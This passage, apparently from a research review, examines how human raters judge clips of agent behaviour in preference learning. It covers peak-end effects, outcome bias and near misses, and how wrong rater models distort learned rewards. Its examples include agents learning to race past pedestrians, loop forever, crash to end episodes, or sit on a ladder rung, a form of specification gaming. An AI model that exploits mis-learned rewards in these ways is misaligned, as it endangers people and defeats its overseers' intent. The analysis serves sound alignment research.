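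The rule can fail in very short sequences too. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (Mah, 2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The rule predicts that a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one will please people less than the very desirable gift alone, because the lesser gift makes the ending worse. This happened in an earlier study, but not in any age group in these experiments.

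### Short tasks on a screen

Studies of software use come closer to annotation, because the experience is brief and on a screen. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, cite earlier findings of peak-end patterns in online video viewing, mobile shopping and simple slider tasks, and report two experiments of their own with a vocabulary app.

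In one study, 32 students learned either four words, which took about 60 seconds on average, or eight, which took about 115. Both groups gave similar overall ratings of how pleasant the task was (7.0 out of 9 for four words and 6.7 for eight). The average of the peak and end ratings correlated at 0.76 with these overall ratings, whereas the average rating over all the pages correlated at only 0.31. The difference between these correlations was statistically significant for all 32 students together and for the 16 who learned eight words, but not for the 16 who learned four.

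In the other experiment, 56 students learned eight words. Xie and Li added brighter colours and a cartoon figure to the page announcing that the task was complete, the final check-in page, both or neither. They treated the completion page as the likely peak, but the evidence for this was weak, since it had been the high point for only 6 of the 16 students who learned eight words in the first experiment.

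The students rated each page and the whole task on a scale from −4 to 4, so we can compare the results with the peak-end formula. Decoration raised the completion page's rating by 1.29 and the check-in page's by 1.14. If these pages were the peak and the end, half of each increase should show up in the overall rating.

| Pages decorated | Rise the formula predicts | Rise in the overall rating |
|---|---|---|
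| Completion page | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Check-in page | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Both | 1.22 | 1.27 |

The formula is close when both pages were decorated, but it underestimates the effect of decorating only one. An average does much worse, because the task had about nineteen pages, and if they all counted equally, decorating one would have raised the overall rating by less than 0.1. One or two moments can clearly have far more influence than their share of the time. However, these moments were pleasant and came at or near the end, so the experiment is better evidence about late moments than about a bad moment in the middle.

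Two other experiments varied the position of a negative item in a sequence. Karlsson-Larsson and colleagues showed 464 people online sets of three pictures: a wildfire, a healthy forest, and someone doing something good for the environment. Each picture stayed up for six seconds, so a set lasted 18 seconds, close to the length of a training clip. The last picture in a set influenced people's feelings more than the earlier ones, and wildfires had a stronger influence than forests. But the question after each set was how people felt right now, which the picture they had just seen would naturally affect, whereas a rater has to judge the whole clip.

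In *Retrospective evaluations of sequences*, Poirier, Kusev and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate how pleasant each list of words was as a whole. The ratings depended on where in the list a negative word appeared, whereas adding up or averaging the words would give the same rating wherever it appeared. A list with one negative word has the same structure as a drive with one dangerous second, but reading words is very different from watching a car.

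### What changes when the task is annotation

Nearly all of these people were reporting their own feelings. A rater evaluates someone else's conduct, and can disapprove of a car that runs a red light on an empty road without being frightened by it. Li, Yi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between pain, which is a sensation, and a patient's appraisal of a consultation. They argue that patients may also judge a whole consultation by a few salient moments, but that findings about pain aren't enough to show this. The same caution applies to the older evidence from doctors and others who judged someone else's discomfort.

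Some annotation researchers assume the rule holds. *PREFAB* (2026) uses it to reduce the work of people who label their own emotions, and cites evidence that peak-end bias strongly affects labels given afterwards. The paper acknowledges that most research on the rule covers single, discrete experiences, while its annotators go through continuous episodes in which events overlap. People who rate agents face similar material, but *PREFAB*'s labels describe feelings, so its evidence doesn't settle how people would label good and bad driving.

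Clips are also very short. Karlsson-Larsson and colleagues cite evidence that peak and end effects grow stronger as sequences get longer. The result for the four-word group in the vocabulary experiment is consistent with this, though 16 students are too few to show it. Lim and colleagues found that a plain average worked best for sequences of only four pictures. In the three-move clips of the delivery game, the peak and the end can be two of the three moves, so the peak-end rule leaves out only one.

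Duration neglect may be weaker when people compare clips. According to Li, Yi and colleagues, duration counts for more when something draws attention to it. Playing two clips of different lengths side by side does this, because one stops first. Mixed material may also weaken duration neglect. In a conference poster by Li and Lapate (2022), people who saw varied, changing emotional sequences showed a peak-end effect but did not neglect duration. Many training sets give every clip the same length, so duration can't affect the comparison.

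Showing clips side by side also divides the rater's attention. A rater who is looking at the other clip during a one-second close call can't give it any weight. None of the rater models includes this effect. An algorithm would probably treat the resulting choice as noise, or as evidence that the rater doesn't mind close calls.

The wording of the question can also change how much peaks and ends count. In research on well-being, Scharbert and colleagues (2025) found that the influence of peaks and ends depended on whether people made a global judgement or answered a more specific question. People asked "Which drive was better?" make a very global judgement, while Waymo's raters deduct points for particular faults, so evidence about one group may not apply to the other.

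### Does looping the clips help?

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, designed their rating screen with the peak-end rule in mind. Like most researchers, they assume partial return, but they acknowledge that this assumption is popular because it is mathematically convenient rather than because good psychological evidence supports it.

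Bewley and Lecue showed raters two short videos side by side, so that neither came first. The videos looped and raters had no time limit, so they could rewatch every part as often as they liked. The researchers hoped that this would "partially mitigate the peak-end effect", but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

Looping may weaken the effect of the end more than that of the peak, because a repeating clip's last second leads straight back to its first and the rater can stop watching at any point, while the most intense moment still recurs with every loop. If looping removed only the extra weight on the end, the rating might depend entirely on the worst moment. The fast drive would then score −6, and the rater would pick the slow clip with probability 0.998 instead of 0.94. If looping led raters to weigh every second equally, that probability would fall to 0.48. Weakening the peak-end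 effect could therefore make raters either more sensitive to the close call or much less sensitive, depending on which part of the effect is weakened.

Two of the experiments above happened to include a replay, with conflicting results. Strijbosch and colleagues had their students watch the film again between the two overall ratings, to mark where each part began and ended. The average then replaced the most positive moment as the best predictor of the overall rating. The researchers attribute the change to the passing of a week, but seeing the film again and rating it part by part could also have produced it. Xie and Li replayed a recording of the whole vocabulary task before asking for the overall rating, and the peak and end still predicted that rating far better than the average did.

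Neither study had a comparison group without a replay, and in both, people rated the parts separately, which a rater watching a loop doesn't do. Still, the vocabulary experiment suggests that one extra viewing isn't enough to make people judge by the average. Researchers could test the effect of looping by randomly assigning raters to see the same pairs of clips either once or on a loop.

### No head-to-head test on agents

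*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing this on robots. It uses 876 corrections by 120 people, who watched a robot carry out a task and could pause and redirect it when they didn't like what it was doing. Wang used the moments before each interruption to learn how highly people valued the robot's behaviour, and tried two assumptions about how that value changes over those moments. Under one, it falls steadily until the person steps in. Under the other, inspired by the peak-end rule, it rises to a peak and then drops.

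Information from before the interruptions was good for predicting when people would correct the robot, while the corrections themselves were better for working out what people wanted it to do. This doesn't test the peak-end rule, because the peak in Wang's model is the best moment before things go wrong, and people interrupted the robot rather than judging whole trajectories. To value a whole stretch of behaviour, Wang's method takes a plain average over its steps.

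Interruptions could still be useful for a proper test, because they show when a person found the behaviour unacceptable without relying on that person's memory. Researchers could let one group interrupt an agent and ask another group to rate recordings of the same behaviour. They could then check whether the overall ratings follow the worst moments, the last ones or all of them.

No published study seems to have fitted peak-end, regret and partial return to the same ratings of agents. Knox and colleagues compared regret with partial return, but not with peak-end. The psychologists compared peaks and ends with averages, but their participants weren't judging an agent's decisions, so regret didn't apply. The model that fit best in either comparison could easily fit worse than one that wasn't included.

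The two drives show what a full comparison would need. The table gives each model's probability that a rater picks the slow clip, for the original pair and three variations. It assumes that nobody gets hurt and every second of a longer close call carries the same risk.

| Version | Total reward | Regret | Average felt value | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | under 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
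| Close call lasts three seconds | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Close call comes in the last second | under 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.998 |
| Ten more seconds of clear road in both clips | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.94 |

The exact probabilities depend on the invented numbers and on how consistent raters are, so a researcher should look at which changes affect the ratings. Moving the close call affects only a peak-end rater. Making it longer affects raters who judge by regret or by the average, but not the other two. Adding clear road makes the regret and average raters more favourable to the fast clip but doesn't affect the peak-end rater.

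Every change in the table moves regret and the average in the same direction, so a researcher needs another kind of clip to tell them apart. They could, for example, film the same pass from much nearer the pedestrian, which would make the close call look more alarming without changing the danger. A rater who averages felt values should then rate the fast drive even lower, while one who judges the decision should give the same answer as before, provided the new angle doesn't change their estimate of the risk.

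## Do raters mark down a danger that did no harm?

The rater models differ most when an agent takes a serious risk but causes no harm, as the car does in the fast clip. To isolate the effect of luck, we can compare that clip with a version in which the driving is identical but the car hits the pedestrian. This takes 100 off the reward and has a felt value of −50, which is also an invented number. Higher scores are better in this table, so regret has a minus sign.

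| Rater model | Fast clip, nobody hurt | Fast clip, pedestrian hit | Chance of picking the slow clip when nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 10 | −90 | under 0.001 |
| Change in expected return | 0.8 | −99.2 | under 0.001 |
| Regret | −9.2 | −9.2 | 0.88 |
| Peak-end, rater alarmed by the close call | −2.5 | −24.5 | 0.94 |
| Peak-end, rater not alarmed | 1 | −24.5 | 0.31 |

Regret is the same in both versions, while total reward and change in expected return penalise the pass only if the car hits someone. The peak-end score counts the close call only if it feels worse than −1 to the rater, because otherwise it isn't the most intense moment.

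So we need to know whether people can judge a decision separately from its result, and whether a danger still alarms them once they know it did no harm.

### Judging a decision by its result

Letting a result influence the verdict is *outcome bias* only if the result reveals nothing relevant about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, demonstrated this bias by holding the decision constant and changing only the result. In their first experiment, 20 students rated the thinking behind medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would raise the man's life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all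 the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70.

People might suspect that a physician whose patient died had missed something, so Baron and Hershey also tried gambles on a fair roulette wheel. This time, 40 people gave ratings from −30 to 30. A man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

The result of the option he didn't choose also mattered. When he took the certain $200, people rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. This is a problem for side-by-side clips, because a rater who has just seen the fast car race past a pedestrian without hitting anyone may think the slow car was cautious for no reason.

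In another experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose gambles on their behalf. After the classmate won twice, 18 became more willing and one less. After two losses, five became more willing and 20 less. The rest didn't change their answers.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 online workers, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. The 44 workers who said that the outcome shouldn't count still showed a gap of 0.64.

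This is strong evidence that results influence how people judge decisions, but the heart operation differs from a near miss. The operation was a reasonable gamble because a 92% chance of living another 15 years averages 13.8 years, compared with 10 years without it. People marked down a sound decision that ended badly, whereas a rater of the fast clip might excuse a bad decision that ended well. Neither study asked people to rate the decision without knowing the result, as Aiyer and colleagues point out, so we can't tell how much a success raises the rating and how much a failure lowers it.

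The nearest match in Baron and Hershey's experiments is a physician who skips a cancer test. On average, people disapproved of this, although the test was too inaccurate to have changed the treatment. In an experiment with 41 people, the average rating was −9.3 if the patient turned out to have cancer and −1.0 if she didn't, so a good outcome removed most of the disapproval. But in a later experiment with 29 people, the average ratings were −11.0 and −10.5, so the outcome made almost no difference.

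### When the result is evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that judging a decision by its result can be reasonable when the judge knows less than the decision-maker did. Raters of driving clips are often in this position, because nobody has told them how likely a collision was.

A harmless result is usually weak evidence of safety, though. Suppose a rater thinks passing a pedestrian this closely carries either a 1% or a 10% risk of collision, and considers both equally likely. The rater's average estimate is 5.5%. After the rater sees one pass without a collision, the estimate should fall only to 5.3%, because a harmless pass was likely either way. After a collision, it should rise to 9.2%. A rater who doesn't know the odds therefore has good reason to judge the car more harshly after a crash, but almost no reason to judge it more kindly after a near miss.

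### What people learn from a lucky escape

People often treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped prevent a failure. The ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from the ratings after a failure. If people judge cars the same way, raters will see the fast clip as a good drive.

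In a second set of studies, people who knew about an earlier near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to a lower *felt* risk, meaning that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A rater might say, if asked, that the car had a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian, but still rate the drive as if the danger were much smaller. This would weaken the penalty under the peak-end rule and mislead an algorithm that assumes regret based on the real odds.

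The effect could build up over a day of annotation. Most dangerous passes end harmlessly, so a rater who watches hundreds of clips will see many risks that did no harm, and may become less alarmed by the next one. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, suggest that near misses can have this effect because people seem to mistake good luck for a sign that they can withstand the hazard.

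But a near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People who see it as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger and take more risks, while people who see it as a disaster that *almost* happened take more precautions. The pattern held across levels of expertise and for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

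In an article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, near-miss researchers call these two kinds of event "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. One of their examples is a house that survives a mudslide because trees happen to be in the way. The owner could conclude that the house is safe there or that it was nearly destroyed.

A rater's interpretation could depend on details unrelated to the quality of the driving. A car passing at the same speed and distance looks like it almost caused an accident if the pedestrian jumps back in fright, but looks like it is driving normally if the pedestrian is looking at a phone and walks on. Instructions probably matter too. Waymo tells its raters to deduct points for near misses, which should encourage the stricter interpretation. Raters who only have to say which drive was better get no such prompt.

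### The car on the cliff edge

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that raters should also consider how well the agent will drive after training. They imagine a car that can reach its destination by a short route along the edge of a cliff or by a longer route away from it. A rater may prefer a clip of the car safely completing the short route because that route is faster. But the trained car may not copy the clip perfectly, and a small error at the edge of a cliff is fatal. Preferring the more efficient clip can therefore lead to a worse policy.

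Total reward doesn't capture this, because nothing bad happens in the clip. Regret does account for bad luck in the outside world, but it assumes that the agent acts optimally after each step, and an optimal driver wouldn't go over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal agent with the agent that the rater has in mind:

score of a clip = sum over steps of (action value − state value), where both values assume that the imagined agent acts from then on

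They illustrate this with a small decision problem. A safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky one leads to a choice between a move that gives +10 and one that gives −10. An optimal agent always picks the +10, so a rater who judges by regret prefers the risky action. But if the agent picks the wrong move with probability p, the risky action is worth 10 − 20p on average. At p = 0.6 this is −2, so the rater should prefer the safe action.

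This change makes no difference to the two drives past the pedestrian. Both cars are equally well placed after each second, so the rater's view of how they will drive later cancels out, and the probability of picking the slow clip stays at 0.88. The change matters when a risky move leaves the agent in a position that takes skill to get out of, such as on a cliff edge or in the oncoming lane halfway through overtaking.

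Dandekar and colleagues also prove that if a mistaken belief leads a rater to misjudge the value of one action by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an error of one point lowers the return by at most ten points. The proof covers one-step clips, perfectly consistent raters and an agent that follows every preference.

They then tested the idea with simulated raters on a seven-by-seven grid. Reaching the goal gave +200, falling off a cliff gave −200, and every other move gave −1. The agent moved at random some of the time, and the raters either knew how often or assumed the wrong rate. The table compares the average returns of agents trained by raters who assumed no random moves with those of agents trained by raters who knew the true rate.

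| Share of random moves | Rater assumes none | Rater knows the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Raters' knowledge of the agent's limits helped when the agent was very clumsy, because agents trained by overconfident raters learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off. But the improvement was small, and at 10% the raters with the wrong belief produced the better agent. The experiment shows that assuming a perfect agent can do harm, but doesn't show that an accurate belief is always best.

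### What the human raters did

In a separate experiment, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 online participants and analysed the answers of 138 who passed attention checks. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of new clips. The clips in each pair showed the same route for the same length of time, but one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. In one pair, one car overtook a slow vehicle and the other stayed behind it.

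People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, effect size Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person from each group at random, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious of the two. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

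Raters seem to think about harm that isn't on the screen, and how much they worry depends on what they believe about the car. The experiment doesn't show how they judge a near miss compared with a crash, because every clip they compared showed legal driving without harm. Crashes appeared only in the introductory video and the attention checks.

### Can raters see danger coming?

The brick-wall clips also suggest that raters can respond to harm that hasn't happened, since most people would probably prefer a scrape to a car speeding towards a wall. But that clip stops before the crash, so the rater doesn't see a safe outcome. By the end of the fast clip, the rater knows that the pedestrian is fine, so to mark it down they have to recognise the danger and still count it after the good result.

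The rater also has to know roughly how large the risk was. In the two drives, racing past the pedestrian is better than slowing down if the chance of a collision is below 0.8%, because one second at full speed earns only 0.8 more than one second of crawling, and a collision loses 100. Most people can see that a car passed uncomfortably close, but few could tell from a video whether the risk was 0.5% or 2%.

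Finally, to judge how bad the decision was, the rater has to know what else the car could have done. If another vehicle was following closely, braking might have been more dangerous than driving on, but a clip from the car's front camera wouldn't show that vehicle.

### The same pass with and without harm

A direct test would show raters the same risky action with different results. A researcher could use a simulator to make four versions of one drive:

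- the car races past the pedestrian and misses;
- it drives identically but hits the pedestrian;
- the clip stops just before the car reaches the pedestrian;
- the car drives at the same speed on an empty road.

Each rater should score only one version, because many of Baron and Hershey's students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. Raters who judge decisions should give the near miss the same low score as the collision. Raters who judge results should score it as high as the empty road, much as managers in Dillon and Tinsley's work got similar ratings for near misses and successes. A peak-end rater who found the close call alarming should score the near miss between the collision and the empty road.

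The clip that stops early would provide the comparison that the outcome bias experiments lacked. If it scores lower than the near miss, the harmless ending has made raters more lenient. The researcher should also tell half the raters that the chance of a collision was 10%. If these raters give the near miss and the collision similar scores, the other raters were probably using the result to estimate the risk, and telling raters the odds could correct their judgements. If a large gap remains, raters are judging the car by what happened to follow, even when they know the risk.

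## What the wrong rater model does to a learned reward

An algorithm that assumes partial return finds the rewards whose sums come closest to the ratings, even if the raters judged some other way. Nothing in the training process reveals the mismatch, and the agent trains on those rewards as if they were what the raters wanted.

### A peak-end rating read as a sum

Suppose raters score a clip by averaging its most intense moment and its last one. The calculation below is a made-up example without noise, so every rating equals this peak-end score. As in the two drives, an ordinary second, at full speed on a clear road, feels like +1, a second of crawling +0.2 and a dangerous second −6. A dangerous second is therefore 7 worse than an ordinary one, and a second of crawling is 0.8 worse.

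A clip of T seconds at full speed scores 1, because its peak and its end are both +1. A clip of T seconds of crawling scores 0.2. The gap is 0.8 however long the clips are, so an algorithm that treats the scores as sums divides it among the T seconds and learns a reward for crawling that is only 0.8/T per second lower than for full speed. Every difference in reward between ordinary paces shrinks to 1/T of its real size.

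Now put k dangerous seconds in the middle of the full-speed clip. The peak becomes −6, the end stays at +1, and the score falls from 1 to −2.5. This drop of 3.5 is the same whether the danger lasts one second or eight, and the algorithm divides it among the dangerous seconds:

learned penalty per dangerous second = 3.5 / k

The real penalty is 7, so danger shrinks to 1/(2k) of its size while pace shrinks to 1/T. The agent's behaviour depends on how the two compare:

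weight on danger relative to pace = T / (2k)

At a weight of 1, the agent would trade speed against danger exactly as the felt values imply. For ten-second clips, the results are:

| Training clips | Learned penalty per dangerous second | Weight relative to pace | Seconds of crawling the agent accepts to avoid one dangerous second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trade-off | 7 | 1 | 8.8 |
| One dangerous second in the middle | 3.5 | 5 | 43.8 |
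| Eight dangerous seconds in the middle | 0.44 | 0.625 | 5.5 |
| One dangerous second at the very end | 7 | 10 | 87.5 |

The fit punishes danger too much when it fills less than half the clip and too little when it fills more. The penalty also depends on choices that have nothing to do with danger. Doubling the clip to 20 seconds doubles the weight on a one-second danger, and so does ending the clip right after the danger. The result doesn't depend on using felt values as the standard. The true average reward for racing past the pedestrian is 10 lower than for an ordinary second, and by that measure one dangerous second in the middle of the clip still gets 3.5 times its proper weight.

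A fivefold penalty is an unreliable safety margin, because real training sets mix brief and long dangers and a single learned penalty has to serve for both. Suppose half the dangerous clips contain one dangerous second and half contain eight, and raters score each against a clear-road clip. A least-squares fit gives a penalty of 0.48 per second, because the clips with more dangerous seconds have more influence on it. The weight of danger relative to pace is then 0.69. The learned reward also under-punishes the one-second danger, although raters marked it down as heavily as the eight-second one.

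Simulations have so far tested only the part of the rule about endings. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests algorithms on a set of benchmark tasks, using artificial raters with various faults. One rater gives each step 10% less weight than the next, so the first step of a ten-step clip counts 0.39 times as much as the last. The algorithms all assumed partial return. Agents often did badly when the raters gave wrong answers at random.

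A bias towards the end should do little harm by itself if danger can come at any point in a clip. Late dangers count for too much and early ones for too little, but over many clips a dangerous second gets the same average weight as an ordinary one. Overweighting the peak doesn't average out, because the worst moment dominates wherever it comes. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) combines the same end-weighted rater with four other faults, and the learned rewards differ substantially from the true ones. The combination makes it hard to tell how much the end-weighting contributed, and neither simulation includes a rater who overweights the worst moment.

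### Near misses that cost nothing

Raters with a strong outcome bias cause a different error. If every clip of the car racing past a pedestrian ends harmlessly, they treat that second like any other, and the learned reward for it is +1, with no penalty for the near miss. The agent then races past every pedestrian it meets. Collecting more ratings of the same kind only increases the algorithm's confidence in the wrong reward.

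Including collisions in the training clips may not correct this. Suppose one pass in ten ends in a collision, and the algorithm learns a single reward for racing past, regardless of the outcome. If raters give numerical scores, nine safe passes at +1 and one collision at −99 correctly average −9. But comparisons record only which clip the rater preferred, not how much worse the other was. Raters who compare just that one second prefer a lucky pass to slowing down 69% of the time and almost never prefer a collision, so they choose racing past in 62% of all comparisons. On the logistic curve, 62% corresponds to a reward about 0.5 points higher for racing past than for slowing down, when it should be 9.2 points lower.

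An algorithm that can assign a separate reward to the collision will do better, since it can penalize that event directly. It still needs enough collisions to learn from, and they are rare in ordinary driving data.

Raters who do think about the odds may make the opposite mistake. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving among pedestrians. They ran each possible move 50 times, with different results, and artificial raters compared the whole spread of outcomes. Some raters weighted outcomes by their probability. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people handle risk. In this theory, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and give rare events more weight than their probability. With the standard settings, a 1% chance of a loss counts as about 6%.

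An algorithm that assumed raters used plain averages made worse choices for the risk-sensitive raters than one that modelled their attitude to risk, and extra comparisons didn't close the gap. Tung and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm distorted the rewards to account for the raters' caution. It learned better than the other algorithm when raters did use plain averages. The experiment shows the effect of such a mismatch, but it can't show how common the mismatch is because no people took part.

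### Advantage mistaken for reward

When raters judge decisions, assuming partial return does much less harm. Both rater models add up one number per step, either the reward or the *optimal advantage* (regret with the sign reversed), so an algorithm that fits a sum will learn whichever number the raters used. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the algorithm learns the advantage from such raters and then uses it as a reward.

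In the two drives, the learned reward on a clear road would be 0 for full speed and −0.8 for crawling. At the pedestrian, it would be 0 for slowing down and −9.2 for racing past, which is the full penalty for the near miss.

Knox and colleagues prove that an agent that uses exact advantages as rewards learns to behave optimally. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage, so an agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by choosing a best action every time. The discount factor makes no difference, because the value of every future state is also 0. These rewards are also easy to learn from, because each one already reflects an action's long-run consequences. In 100 simulated grid worlds, agents learned faster from a fitted advantage than from the true reward.

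This may explain why partial return has worked so well in practice despite its poor match with people's choices. It also helps justify a common shortcut in training chatbots, where developers choose each reply as if the conversation would end there. The shortcut is correct if the learned number is an advantage, but hard to defend if it is a reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites the same result when it considers learning safe behaviour from regret-based ratings, although it then uses a method that learns the policy directly.

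The proof requires the highest reward in every state to be 0. Ratings of equal-length clips don't guarantee this, since a constant added to every step can't be detected from them. Suppose the fitted rewards are all 0.5 too high. A car that circles the block with a regret of 0.2 per second then earns +0.3 per second, and can keep earning reward by never arriving. If the fitted rewards are too low, the agent again has an incentive to end the drive early, even by crashing.

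Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds. They predicted that an agent would never finish if some loop, meaning a path back to the same state, had a positive total reward, and would always finish if every loop had a negative one. In 1,080 training runs, they compared using the fitted advantage as a reward with taking the action that had the highest fitted advantage. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and 73 of those differences went in the predicted direction. Using the fitted advantage as a reward sometimes helped, because a bias towards finishing is useful when finishing is the right thing to do.

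They suggest letting clips run past the end of the task, with added steps that earn zero reward. Comparisons with these steps show how the rewards of ordinary steps compare with zero. This brought the highest learned value in each state much closer to 0, but not all the way. The choice of clips also matters with human raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that partial return performed poorly on some of their ratings from the delivery game. They suspect this happened because those ratings lacked the specially selected pairs that earlier researchers had used.

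A learned advantage also reflects the level of risk where it was learned. If the chance of a collision were 0.5%, racing past would average +0.5 and slowing down would be the mistake. An agent that learned its rewards at that risk and then moved to a city with a 10% risk would keep racing past pedestrians. The same happens if the risk was always 10% but the raters believed it was 0.5%, because the learned rewards suit the world the raters imagine, as Marklund and Van Roy point out.

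An algorithm can also learn the wrong behavior if it assumes raters judge by regret when they actually add up rewards. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with a good state and a bad one. Each step spent in the good state has a slightly negative reward, moving to the bad state has a reward of zero, and each step spent in the bad state has a reward of −1. Raters who see one-step clips and add up rewards will prefer the move. An algorithm that assumes they judge by regret will infer that moving is the better choice and send the agent to the bad state.

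### Means mistaken for ends

Raters who judge by bootstrapped return count both the rewards within the clip and the value they expect afterwards. An algorithm that assumes partial return may treat that expected value as a reward in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out in an example with only three states.

The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching the means state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the end state, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. We can work through the example with a chance of 1 in 15 and a large reward of 20, two values from the paper's illustrations.

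An agent that always moves on takes 17 steps per round on average: 15 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 19 points per round, or 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to stay at the means forever, which earns −1 per step.

| State | True reward | Value, compared with the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 16.8 |
| End | 20 | 18.9 |

The means has a high value because the end is one step away. Suppose raters compare pairs of single moves that start in the same state. The reward of the starting state is the same for both moves and cancels, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states the agent reaches. Marklund and colleagues prove that an algorithm that assumes partial return learns the value function as the reward, up to a constant, if it has unlimited comparisons of this kind and they link all the states.

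Under these learned rewards, a full round earns 35.6 points in 17 steps, or 2.1 per step, while staying at the means earns 16.8 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets the worst possible true result. A second theorem shows that this happens whenever the chance of leaving the common state is between 0 and 1 and the reward at the end is above a modest threshold (about 1.08 when the chance is 1 in 15).

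Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, but this needn't solve the problem. Let β be the share of value in the mixture:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, the agent gets stuck if the reward at the end is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. With the numbers above, a share of about 13% is enough.

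The example depends on the agent being unable to visit the rewarding state often but able to stay in a state that is valuable only for what it leads to. Some video games meet both conditions. In experiments by Borja Ibarz and colleagues in 2018, an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung and never fetched the key. Similarly, a car rewarded for being about to arrive has a reason to stop just short of its destination.

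The same confusion can make an agent choose the more dangerous way past a pedestrian. Suppose a collision has a reward of −100. A slow approach takes eight seconds and ends with a 2% risk of collision, while a fast approach takes one second and ends with a 10% risk. Ignoring progress, the car's expected return is 2 points lower than on a clear road throughout the slow approach, and 10 points lower throughout the fast one. An algorithm that treats these values as rewards for each second subtracts 2 points eight times for the slow approach and 10 points once for the fast one. The totals are −16 and −10, so the agent learns to take the fast approach.

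Advantage avoids this problem because it compares each action with the best one available from the same state. In the three-state example, staying at the means has an advantage of −2.1, so an agent trained on advantages would leave. An agent trained on values would instead stay and collect the 16.8 again at every step. Real raters may fall in between, since players of the delivery game gave the starting state only about half the weight that regret requires.

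Prospects can even reverse the learned order of two rewards. In an example by Marklund and Van Roy, one action earns 0 and leads to a state worth 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state worth −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so raters pick the first action 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough in the training data, the algorithm learns a higher reward for the first action.

They also work out which combinations of rater and algorithm recover the rater's goals, given unlimited ratings:

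| How raters judge | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table, but the analysis doesn't include peak-end raters. Adding an estimate for the final state wouldn't turn their scores into sums.

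### How wrong a rater model can be

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the learned reward. Most of the general theory is about inferring rewards from people's own actions, and applies to ratings only by analogy.

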